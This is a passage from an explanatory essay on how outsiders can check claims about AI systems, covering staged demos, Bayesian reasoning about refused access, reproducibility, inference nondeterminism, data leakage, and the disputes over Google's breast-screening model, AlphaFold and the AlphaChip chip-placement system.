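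In one scene of the video, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from moving hands. Google's own technical write-up showed that the model had received three photographs together, with a hint that it was a game. Gemini could do this easier task, but viewers thought it could recognise the game from the moving hands.

Reflection 70B raised a different suspicion, that a privately hosted model was secretly using another company's. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the AI company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He had trained it further from Meta's Llama 3.1, and he published the weights. Outsiders ran them and could not reproduce the announced scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered some testers online access to a private version, which did better. Users then found signs that this version was passing their questions to Anthropic's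 model Claude.

Timing tests meant to catch hidden people would not catch a hidden model, which answers as fast as the real one. Running the published weights avoids the problem, because the tester then knows which model is answering. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, denied that Claude was behind the service. He later released code, data and an account of what went wrong. He conceded that an error in the testing code had inflated some of the scores, but the accusation of deliberate fraud remained unproven.

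### How much a refusal reveals

Outsiders may take a company's refusal to let them examine its system as a sign of fraud. How strong a sign it is depends on how often honest companies refuse. In an invented example, 100 of 2,000 AI companies (5%) are frauds. Outsiders ask all 2,000 for access, and 95% of the frauds refuse.

| | If 70% of honest companies refuse | If 10% of honest companies refuse |
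|---|---|---|
| Frauds that refuse | 95 | 95 |
| Honest companies that refuse | 1,330 | 190 |
| Chance that a company that refuses is a fraud | 95 ÷ 1,425 ≈ 7% | 95 ÷ 285 ≈ 33% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of fraud after a refusal as

P(fraud | refusal) = P(refusal | fraud) × P(fraud) ÷ P(refusal)

Frauds refuse at the same rate in both columns. A refusal barely changes the 5% chance that a company is a fraud where secrecy is normal, but it makes fraud more than six times as likely where openness is normal. Even then, two in three of the companies that refuse are honest. The chance also depends on how common fraud is, so if only 1% of companies were frauds, a refusal in the more open industry would raise it to about 9%.

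Honest companies have good reasons to refuse some requests. Competitors could copy published code or weights. Training data and records of use may contain private information. A company may also not own everything it runs, which the SEC said was the case at Presto. The makers of a model that could help criminals cannot recall its weights after publishing them. Other refusals are defensive. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, suspected human help behind a move by IBM's Deep Blue computer and asked to see its logs. IBM refused at the time but published them later, and no evidence ever emerged that a grandmaster had secretly helped.

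A good reason to keep code private may not justify refusing other kinds of access. A company can report what share of its orders workers complete by hand without disclosing how its software works, so "trade secret" is a poor reason for withholding Nate's automation rate. It can also let an independent tester bound to confidentiality run the system. An honest company has fewer reasons to refuse such a test than to keep its code private, so refusing the test is stronger evidence of fraud than keeping the code private.

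The invented example also assumes that frauds rarely grant access, which is reasonable if access means a test they cannot control. In the more open industry, 1,710 honest companies and only 5 frauds would agree to such a test, so agreement would be very reassuring. But the Turk's exhibitor opened the cabinet doors at every show, and Nate's investors were free to use the app. A fraud can offer that kind of access as readily as an honest company, so an observer learns almost nothing from it about whether the machine works.

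## What it takes to reproduce an AI result

Someone who doubts a reported AI result can rerun the original code on the original data, or use that code to train the model again from scratch. Both count as reproduction, which means getting the result again from the original code and data. They can also write a new program from the paper's description, or try the finished model on new data. These checks are called replication, although some fields use the two terms the other way round.

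| Check | Materials needed | What success shows | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The authors' code, data and finished weights, with matching software | The reported figure really comes from this code and data | Bugs in the code, flaws in the data, an unrepresentative test |
| Retrain | The training code, data and settings, with enough computing power | The result does not depend on one lucky training run | Any fault in the shared code or data |
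| Reimplement | A complete description of the method, and usually the same data | The method works without the authors' own code | Faults in the data or in the method as described |
| Test on new data | Use of the finished model, and fresh cases with known answers | The model works on cases like these | Failures on other kinds of case, and a false account of how the model works |

The checks can be roughly ranked by how much of the original work they reuse. Repeating an error won't reveal it, so checks that reuse less can catch more. Anyone who reran the faulty testing code for Reflection 70B, for example, would have got the same inflated scores. The checks don't have to be done in order, so a hospital can test a closed model on its own patients without seeing the code.

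### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model often produces different text when it is rerun on the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice commercial chatbots can still give different answers.

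*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, which brings the total to 1,008, and that rounds to 1,010.

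The order of the additions changes because a server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect the rounding in a user's answer even though none of their text reaches it. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time, but the article shows that a chip can repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

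To measure the effect, the company asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the text.

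The fix was to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, while the repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. A different chip or software version could still change the result.

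People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot turn this fix on or see how busy the server is. If they get two different answers to the same question, that alone is no reason to suspect hidden workers or tampering. Identical answers can still be wrong. If the Qwen model had got Feynman's birthplace wrong, the server with the fix would have repeated the mistake 1,000 times.

### Training the model again

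Retraining rarely reproduces a model exactly. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two successful runs end with different weights, and researchers compare the models' scores instead. Small numerical differences can also do more harm during training than in a conversation. Thinking Machines ran an experiment in which one piece of software ran a model to generate answers and another adjusted the model's weights to favour the good ones. The two rounded numbers differently. When nothing corrected for the mismatch, performance collapsed partway through training, but when their numbers matched exactly, training went smoothly.

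The other obstacle is cost. A hobbyist can retrain Karpathy's 4,192-weight model on a laptop, but few organisations could retrain one with trillions of weights, even if its makers published everything.

A team that writes its own program from the paper avoids copying the authors' bugs, so its success is stronger evidence. Failure is harder to interpret, because the original result may be wrong or the paper may have left out a detail the new team needed. Both sides can then argue for years, as they have over Google's chip-placement system. It helps if the original authors answer questions. The online magazine of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, describes a challenge at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference in which 98 researchers tried to reproduce papers that were still under open review and could easily put questions to the authors while they worked.

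### Data leakage

Data leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model in a way that would not happen in real use, so the model scores better on the test than it would in practice.

Suppose a hospital has several X-rays of each patient, and half of its patients have a certain disease. Researchers shuffle the X-rays, train a model on most of them and keep 100 for the test. Of these 100, 80 come from patients whose other X-rays were in the training data. The model learns to identify patients by the shape of their ribs and to match each one to a diagnosis, but it learns nothing about the disease. It gets all 80 of those X-rays right. On the other 20 it does no better than chance and gets about 10 right, so its total score is about 90%.

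Anyone who reruns this code on this data will get 90%. Retraining the model will give about the same score, and so will a new program that follows the paper's description and shuffles the X-rays in the same way. But the model will be right about half the time on patients from another hospital, so the result is wrong even though it can be reproduced.

Leakage can also occur when researchers use the whole dataset to fill gaps in their records before setting the test cases aside. Or they may give the model an input that reveals the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure tablets when the model is meant to predict high blood pressure.

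Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews in which specialists had looked for such errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields, from medicine to computer security, and together found errors affecting 329 papers. One review found problems in all 30 of the computer-security papers it examined, and another in 11 of 58 papers on software engineering. Some reviews reported only a single faulty paper, so the survey cannot give an error rate for science as a whole, but it does show that the problem occurs in many disciplines.

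Kapoor and Narayanan then examined civil war prediction, where researchers believed that complex learned models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method based on a weighted sum much like the spam filter's. They found leakage in every paper that claimed this advantage. Once they corrected it, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Readers could not have found these errors from the papers alone, which is a good argument for publishing code and data, although someone still has to look for the mistakes.

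Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct. They use a separate term, computational reproducibility, for getting the same numbers from the same materials. A result affected by data leakage can be computationally reproducible without being reproducible in their broader sense. Their statement that the civil-war papers "fail to reproduce" can therefore mislead readers who take it to mean that the code gave different numbers. To address leakage, they propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" justifying the separation between training and test data. They found that the sheets would have made the leakage detectable in each civil-war paper, but they made this judgement after they knew where the errors were.

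### Google's breast-screening model

On 1 January 2020 *Nature* published a study by Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, of a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They tested it on nearly 29,000 mammograms from Britain and the United States, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. They reported that the model could match or beat radiologists, but they did not publish its code.

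In October 2020 *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues wrote that the missing code and details undermined the study's scientific value. The system combined three neural networks, and for two of them the study did not give the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) or the length of training. It also left out the settings for augmentation, the random alteration of training images to give the model more variety. Without these details, they argued, nobody outside Google could repeat the training. MIT CSAIL's *Op-ed*, a summary from one critic's university laboratory, reported that outside researchers had been unable to reproduce the findings.

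VentureBeat's *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say* raised the possibility that augmentation had put several versions of the same patient into the data and biased the results. Augmentation makes several versions of an image, which is harmless if they all stay in the training set but causes leakage if some end up in the test set. Nobody showed that this had happened at Google, but an outsider without the code could not rule it out.

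McKinney and colleagues had said in the original paper that their code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to be released, that major components were already public, and that their description was detailed enough for others to follow. In a reply to the critics, they agreed that transparency mattered, and they published an addendum with more training details. They did not own the mammograms, but said researchers could apply for access to their largest source, a British collection called OPTIMAM. They declined to release the trained model because, they wrote, the law on liability for medical AI was unsettled, companies needed a way to pay for developing such products, and a model's weights might expose information about the patients in its training data.

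Google's code would not run elsewhere because it depended on internal tools, but outsiders could still have read it to see how Google separated the training patients from the test patients. Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that licences and privacy can prevent the release of images, but argued that this did not justify withholding code. They suggested publishing the model's predictions alongside the correct answers, which would have let others check the statistics without seeing the mammograms. They recommended protecting the weights with differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person. These methods usually work by adding noise, which can make a model less accurate, so Google's worry about releasing the weights was more reasonable than its case for withholding the code.

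Six years later there is much more evidence about the system, most of it from new data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested version 1.2 on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They followed the women's records for 39 months to count cancers that nobody had noticed at the time. The model flagged 54.1% of the women who turned out to have cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human. That difference was within the limit of five percentage points that the researchers had set in advance. Google had already used images from two of the five services to train or adjust the system, so the researchers guarded against leakage by replacing the women whose images had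 been used.

The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. It would have called back far too many women for further tests, 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had set its alarm threshold using images from around 2016, and mammograms taken in 2023 differed from them. After the team reset the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The large test could not reveal this problem because its images, though from new women, were old. In Google's own summary, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) concede that such systems may need local adjustment and continued monitoring.

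This is good evidence about version 1.2, but it does not settle whether the 2020 figures were right, because they came from an earlier version. The data were new, but several of the authors work for Google, so not all the testers were independent. Other researchers can apply for the images, which takes two to twelve weeks.

Outsiders can also compare systems without the code. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems in the UK screening programme* ran four systems, one of them Google's, on the same 112,621 mammograms that human readers had judged clear, to see which could predict later cancers. Given one woman who later developed cancer and one who did not, the four systems gave the first a higher risk score between 65% and 72% of the time. In November 2026 England launched a trial of AI-assisted screening due to involve nearly 700,000 women over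 three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Scientists believed AlphaFold 2 worked before they could run it. The program, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, and independent judges compare the predictions with those shapes. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

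A contest of this kind tests programs on new data that the developers do not control. They cannot train on the answers or store them in the program, because the answers are not public, and they cannot quietly drop the proteins on which their program did badly.

DeepMind published the code for running AlphaFold 2 and the model's weights in July 2021, but not the training code. The OpenFold project, led by researchers at Columbia University, wrote its own training code, trained the model from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Few people still doubted the result by then, so OpenFold was useful mainly because it let scientists study how the model learned and train their own versions.

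AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures and how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a description of the method but no code. Scientists could use the program only through a website, which limited the number of predictions per day and did not let them try most possible drugs. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said that he had asked for the code and not received it. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, pointing out that the journal's policy called for code. *Nature*'s editors defended their decision, and DeepMind promised to release the program within six months. DeepMind released it in November 2024 and let academics request the weights for non-commercial work. These terms do not meet the usual definitions of open source.

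The protest had a scientific basis as well as a practical one, because AlphaFold 3's published accuracy figures came largely from tests its developers had run themselves. Outsiders therefore had less reason to trust them than they had with AlphaFold 2. Before the code's release, several groups had started writing their own versions from the paper, and some reported similar accuracy.

With working copies available, outsiders could run harder tests. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on about 2,600 structures published after the programs' training cutoff. All four did much worse when the way a molecule bound to its protein was unlike anything in the training data. The developers had also tested on recent structures, but a new structure can closely resemble an old one. The programs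 are still useful, especially for molecules similar to known ones, but an average score makes them look more reliable on unfamiliar molecules than they are.

### Models that their owners replace

A scientist who has a copy of AlphaFold 3 can at least keep it. Much recent research uses commercial language models that run only on the computers of the companies that own them, and those companies regularly update or withdraw the models. After that, even the original authors cannot rerun their experiment.

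Changes to a model can be confusing. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a much-discussed 2023 paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version only 2.4%, so many people concluded that the model had got much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they added numbers that were not, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. The original figures were accurate, and the experiment could be repeated while both versions remained available, but many people had misinterpreted the result.

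Angermeir and colleagues (2025) tested whether published results could be reproduced in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*. Of the 86 papers about language models they found at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, only 18 both used OpenAI's models and supplied research materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough for an attempt. The team could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. Five papers are too few to estimate a general failure rate. Missing files and broken code were obstacles as well as changes in the models, and had already ruled out most of the other 13 papers.

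Researchers can limit the damage by recording the model's exact version and the date, keeping every prompt and answer, and repeating each experiment to show how much the results vary. Others can then use the saved answers to check the analysis, even after the model is no longer available. It also helps to run the same experiment on a model with published weights, which anyone can store and use again years later.

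### AI agents that reproduce papers

People seldom reproduce papers, partly because the work is slow and brings little credit. AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many steps, can now do much of this work.

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues at Princeton published in 2024, tests whether AI agents can do the simplest check, rerunning a paper's code. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent gets a paper's code and data, and must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. At first the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor, one of the test's creators, declared it solved. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95% after people corrected errors in the automatic marking.

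Reimplementation is harder. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tested whether AI agents could recreate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. The examiners reran each agent's program on a clean computer, so an agent could not succeed by copying numbers from the paper. They then marked the work against 8,316 requirements, most of them settled with the papers' authors. The best agent in the first tests scored 21%. On a set of three papers, machine-learning doctoral students scored 41% after 48 hours, higher than the agent they were compared with. Agents have improved greatly since those tests in early 2025, so the scores are better read as an early baseline.

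Cheap reruns could let journals check every paper's code before publication, which would catch missing files, wrong settings and mistyped figures. They would not catch the fault in the X-ray model, because an agent that reran its code would get the same score of 90%. To find the fault, the agent would have to check where the test patients came from. In an experiment reported in 2025, Brodeur and colleagues divided 288 researchers into teams to check social-science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used its help and some left nearly all the work to a chatbot. The teams without AI found the most serious errors. The chatbots were much weaker than those of late 2026, but the result is still a reason not to judge an automated checker only by how often it gets the code to run.

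## The dispute over Google's chip-placement system

Nobody outside Google can rerun the main tests in a 2021 paper on chip design, because the company has never released the chip designs used in them. Researchers have argued since the paper came out about whether its AI system, later named AlphaChip, works as well as its makers claimed. The dispute began with technical questions about running times and rival programs, and grew to include allegations of fraud, a lawsuit and investigations by two publishers.

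### How the system arranges a chip

Part of a chip may contain a few hundred large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and millions of tiny circuits called standard cells. Long wires between these parts can slow the chip and waste power, so designers try to keep connected parts close together without crowding too many wires into one area. Macro placement is the step that sets the positions of the macros.

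Placement software has to estimate wire lengths before the wires exist. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to draw the smallest rectangle around the points a wire must join and add the rectangle's width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

Google's system divides the chip into a grid and puts down one macro at a time, with a neural network choosing the square. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program spreads clusters of standard cells around them. The system then scores the layout. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the score as

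proxy cost = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion

Density measures how full the fullest squares are, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst places. The numbers γ and λ set how much each counts. A lower cost is better, but the cost is only a proxy, because engineers don't know the final wire length, power use and speed until other software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

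The network learns by reinforcement learning. It produces many layouts, and training makes the choices that led to better-scoring layouts more likely. It can start from random weights on each new chip. In the version Google recommends, it is first trained on other chip designs, which is called pre-training, and then trained further on the new chip.

### The claims and the internal study

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on every key measure. The main results came from five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. Google had made a similar claim in an earlier presentation. According to CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement*, the system placed a TPU design within 24 hours, compared with six to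 eight weeks for an engineer. The system's layout had 3% shorter wires but broke 23 more design rules.

The *Nature* paper also reported that Google's system beat RePlAce, an academic program, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps blocks. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score and, mostly early on, some that worsen it, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout.

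Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, doubted the comparison. He and several colleagues tested the methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM in a study called "Stronger Baselines". They concluded that a better version of annealing beat Google's system.

Google refused to let Chatterjee's side publish the draft. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, say that an independent committee at the company found its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say they gave the committee short scripts that made their system do much better than it had in the draft and beat the improved annealing. Chatterjee's side disputes the committee's independence, alleging that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, chaired it.

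Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued, alleging that the company had misrepresented the research while it pursued a large cloud-computing deal. In July 2023 a California judge let the case proceed, finding it plausible that Google had retaliated against him for refusing to take part in conduct he believed was illegal. The judge did not decide whether the research was fraudulent. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

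The original disagreement was about which of two programs produced better layouts. Anyone with both programs and the test blocks could have checked, but outsiders did not have the TPU blocks, so they had to decide whether to believe Google's committee or the engineer Google had fired.

### What Google released

Google published code as Circuit Training in January 2022. Goldie and colleagues call it fully open and say that every line of the learning method is available. They also say another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the release.

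The critics wanted the source code for two functions that Google supplied only as binaries, files that a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. One function spreads out the standard cells and the other calculates the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues had to reverse-engineer both. The critics also wanted the TPU blocks and the annealing program that Google said its system had beaten, but the release included neither.

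The paper and the code sometimes differed. The paper gave both γ and λ as 0.01, the code set them to 1.0 and 0.5, and Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both. Anyone who repeated the experiment had to choose among these values and could later be accused of choosing wrongly.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the code took as input a chip whose parts already had rough positions. Commercial software had supplied these positions, and the *Nature* paper had not mentioned this step. In their tests on Ariane, a public processor design, using such positions shortened the wires by up to 10%. This raised the suspicion that some of the results credited to the AI came from a commercial tool.

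Goldie and colleagues reply that the system used the positions only to even out the sizes of the cell clusters. They call the test contrived because Cheng and colleagues had piled all the parts onto a single point for the comparison, which produced useless clusters. In Google's own test on one TPU block, the wire length was 5,176 with the positions and 5,133 without them. A reader's comment on *Updates Spark Uproar*, a report in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that this block was sparsely filled, so a bad layout may have been unlikely with or without the positions. A later test by Cheng and colleagues supports Google. With the newer code and longer training, they found no benefit from the positions on a different version of Ariane.

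### The 2023 replication

Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring accompanying commentary, in which he urged others to replicate the results. He and his colleagues then tried. They had an interest in the outcome because Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, which Google said it had beaten.

The team ran Google's code on public designs and compared its layouts with those produced by annealing, RePlAce, human experts and a commercial tool from Cadence. They then put every macro layout through the same commercial software, which placed the cells and routed the wires, so they could compare finished chip designs as well as proxy costs.

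Human experts usually beat Google's system, as did annealing and Cadence's commercial tool. Google's code was also slower, taking 32.31 hours compared with 12.5 hours for annealing and 0.05 hours (three minutes) for Cadence's tool, according to Communications of the ACM. When Kahng presented the work in March 2023, Communications of the ACM reported that some specialists did not want to discuss the dispute openly because Google gives research resources to academics.

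### Markov's critique and two investigations

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a long critique of Google's system online in June 2023. A version titled *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) appeared in November 2024 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a leading computing society.

Readers can assess some of his objections without secret data. For instance, the six-hour figure excludes pre-training on 20 other blocks, which Goldie and colleagues say took 48 hours. A company that reuses the pre-trained network can spread that time over many chips, but a reader comparing running times needs to know about it. The paper also claimed to improve chip area, although moving macros within a fixed outline does not change the chip's area.

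Other objections concerned missing information. The paper omitted the number of macros in each TPU block and the skill level of the human designers. It gave results for only five blocks, though Google had many more. Markov took this as a sign of cherry-picking, or reporting only the blocks on which the method did well. When Google later released a pre-trained network without its training data, he warned of data leakage, since any circuit could have been used for both training and testing. Both are possible, but he did not show that either had happened. Results for all the blocks and a list of the training designs could confirm or refute these charges.

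Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and accuse Markov of hiding two conflicts of interest. He co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", which his article treats as independent evidence, and he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. An April 2024 version of his preprint does disclose his job at Synopsys and that Kahng supervised his doctorate. The undisclosed authorship is the more serious complaint, because Markov argued that his sources were more trustworthy since they came from separate groups.

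*Nature* added a note to the paper on 20 September 2023, warning that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. The next day the journal retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his mind about the work, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

The investigation ended in April 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, a *Nature* editor told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the Google team with more detail about the method. The paper has not been retracted. This outcome counts against the accusations of fraud, but *Nature* did not publish any new comparison with rival programs.

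ACM, the society that publishes *Communications*, has attached an expression of concern to Markov's article. As of 2026, ACM was investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures. An expression of concern is a warning to readers while an inquiry continues, not a finding against the author.

### Google's objections and the 2025 replication

Goldie and colleagues argued that the 2023 replication had not tested their method. It had left out pre-training, and they compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. It had used 26 programs to collect practice layouts where Google used 512, and 8 graphics processors where Google used 16. Training had stopped too early on all four designs for which they could see the records. Its test chips used older manufacturing processes, 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's TPU blocks used processes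 below 7 nanometres, at which wires cause congestion at lower densities. They also complained that the conference had not peer-reviewed the paper.

Google's researchers also said they had asked more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the 45-nanometre results and had not received them, so Google could not rerun its critics' tests either.

The San Diego team repeated and extended its study in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. The team published its code, scripts and data, but admitted that it could not regenerate the clustered circuits from 2023 because the clustering program gave different results each time.

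They tested Google's system both from scratch and with the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. The table gives the total length of the finished wires in metres for the 45-nanometre designs.

| Method | Ariane (133 macros) | BlackParrot (220 macros) | MemPool Group (324 macros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, from scratch | 4.65 | 47.79 | 119.61 |
| Google's system, pre-trained | 5.00 | 33.17 | 112.49 |
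| Simulated annealing | 3.98 | 28.94 | 115.23 |
| RePlAce | 5.13 | 26.85 | 113.32 |
| Commercial tool | 4.06 | 23.14 | 102.91 |
| Human experts | 4.68 | 25.92 | 107.60 |

Google was right that pre-training matters. Pre-training shortened the wires by 31% on BlackParrot and 6% on MemPool Group, though it lengthened them on Ariane. Even with pre-training, Google's layouts had 9% to 43% more wire than the commercial tool's.

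The team answered the objection about old manufacturing processes fairly well by adding designs for an academic 7-nanometre process and converting Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane. They could only estimate the wire length on that chip, because Google's file lacked the information needed for routing. The estimates were 0.94 metres for the pre-trained system, 0.80 for annealing and 0.75 for the commercial tool. The ranking was the same when they joined four copies of the chip into one with 532 macros, which they did because Google had said that it used the system on blocks with more than 500.

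The team's answer on computing power is less complete. They now used 256 collecting programs but still only 8 graphics processors. Citing an earlier paper by Google researchers, they argue that 8 are enough and that extra collectors only save time. They also doubled the recommended length of training. Their best evidence is a run on Google's version of Ariane, which reached a proxy cost of 0.761, compared with Google's published 0.787. This makes it unlikely that they had set the system up badly, at least for a small chip.

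Training sometimes failed on larger designs even after the extra time. The same design could train successfully once and fail the next time, on the same machine and with the same starting settings. The team restarted failed runs, but a critic could still argue that Google's engineers would have got them to work.

Google's system did better on some measures other than wire length. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, the pre-trained version came closer than annealing to the required signal timing in six, while annealing had shorter wires in seven. The commercial tool had shorter wires than Google's system in all nine and used far less computing time. Counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, BlackParrot took 21,507 processor-hours with the pre-trained system, 896 with annealing and fewer than 3 with the commercial tool.

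The proxy cost may explain part of the gap. On the 45-nanometre Ariane, Google's system trained from scratch scored

0.102 + 0.5 × 0.518 + 0.5 × 0.973 ≈ 0.848

while the commercial tool scored

0.088 + 0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 1.455 ≈ 1.270

By this measure Google's layout was much better, but its finished wires were 15% longer. Goldie and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism by pointing out that language models also learn from a loosely related task, predicting the next word. That fairly answers the claim that a weak proxy can never work, but it does not show that these layouts were better.

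The 2025 results are strong evidence that the 2021 method does not generally beat established tools on public designs, but weaker evidence about the version Google uses now. Google recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the standard cells. The 2025 team left DREAMPlace out of the main comparison because they were testing the method described in the *Nature* paper.

### Use in Google's own chips

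Google's strongest remaining argument is that it uses the system to design its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10, 15 and 25 of its layouts in three successive TPU generations, plus 7 in another Google processor. They call it absurd to think Google would accept worse chips in a multibillion-dollar project just to defend a paper. That is a good reason to think the layouts are at least adequate, but it doesn't show that a commercial tool would have done worse on the same blocks.

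In an unpublished Google study from May 2020, engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made which layout. Google's system beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Hiding the methods was good practice, but outsiders have only Google's summary of the study. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences forbid them to publish such comparisons. Cheng and colleagues, however, published results from a Cadence tool, and Cadence allowed them to share their scripts.

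Both sets of results could be accurate. Google may have tuned its system to TPU blocks after training it on similar ones, and such a system could do well on those blocks but poorly on an unfamiliar processor. Only someone with access to the TPU blocks could test this.

### What a public test would settle

Specialists have asked Google for years to run its system on public benchmarks, which are chip designs that anyone can download. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told Communications of the ACM that people could not say the claims were wrong, but that Google could have published benchmark evidence. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University said that if the system worked, Google could run the benchmarks itself and astonish everyone. The magazine asked Google for benchmark results but did not get them.

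Goldie and colleagues point to Google's public results on Ariane and on a set of designs from a 2015 contest. Markov replies that the contest designs have only a handful of macros each, so they hardly test a macro placer. Goldie and colleagues also note that no open designs exist for the most advanced manufacturing processes. But the 2025 replication has since made harder designs available, including the 532-macro version of Google's example.

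If Google's engineers ran the current version of AlphaChip on those public designs, nobody could object that the testers had skipped pre-training or used too few processors. They would need to report every design, all the computing time and every failed run, and let outsiders score the layouts with the same software. The results would then show whether AlphaChip beats annealing and commercial tools on these chips, and how much computing time it needs to do so. Google can fairly withhold its TPU blocks as trade secrets, but secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a test on public designs.

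Such a test could not show whether the 2021 figures for the TPU blocks were right. It also could not settle the accusations against individuals, because a team can honestly overestimate its method, and a paper can be misleading even when the method is good. As of 2026, Google had not published such a test, and Mirhoseini and Goldie had moved to a new company, Ricursive. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction published in a journal or at a conference.

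## What published code and weights show

People who doubt a system, as AlphaChip's critics do, need to ask for the part that would let them answer their question. This could be the code, weights, training data or logs, which are records of what the system did.

| What the company discloses | What an outsider can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Which inputs the system takes, and any rules or filters that people wrote | What a learned model inside it will decide, and whether the company really runs this code |
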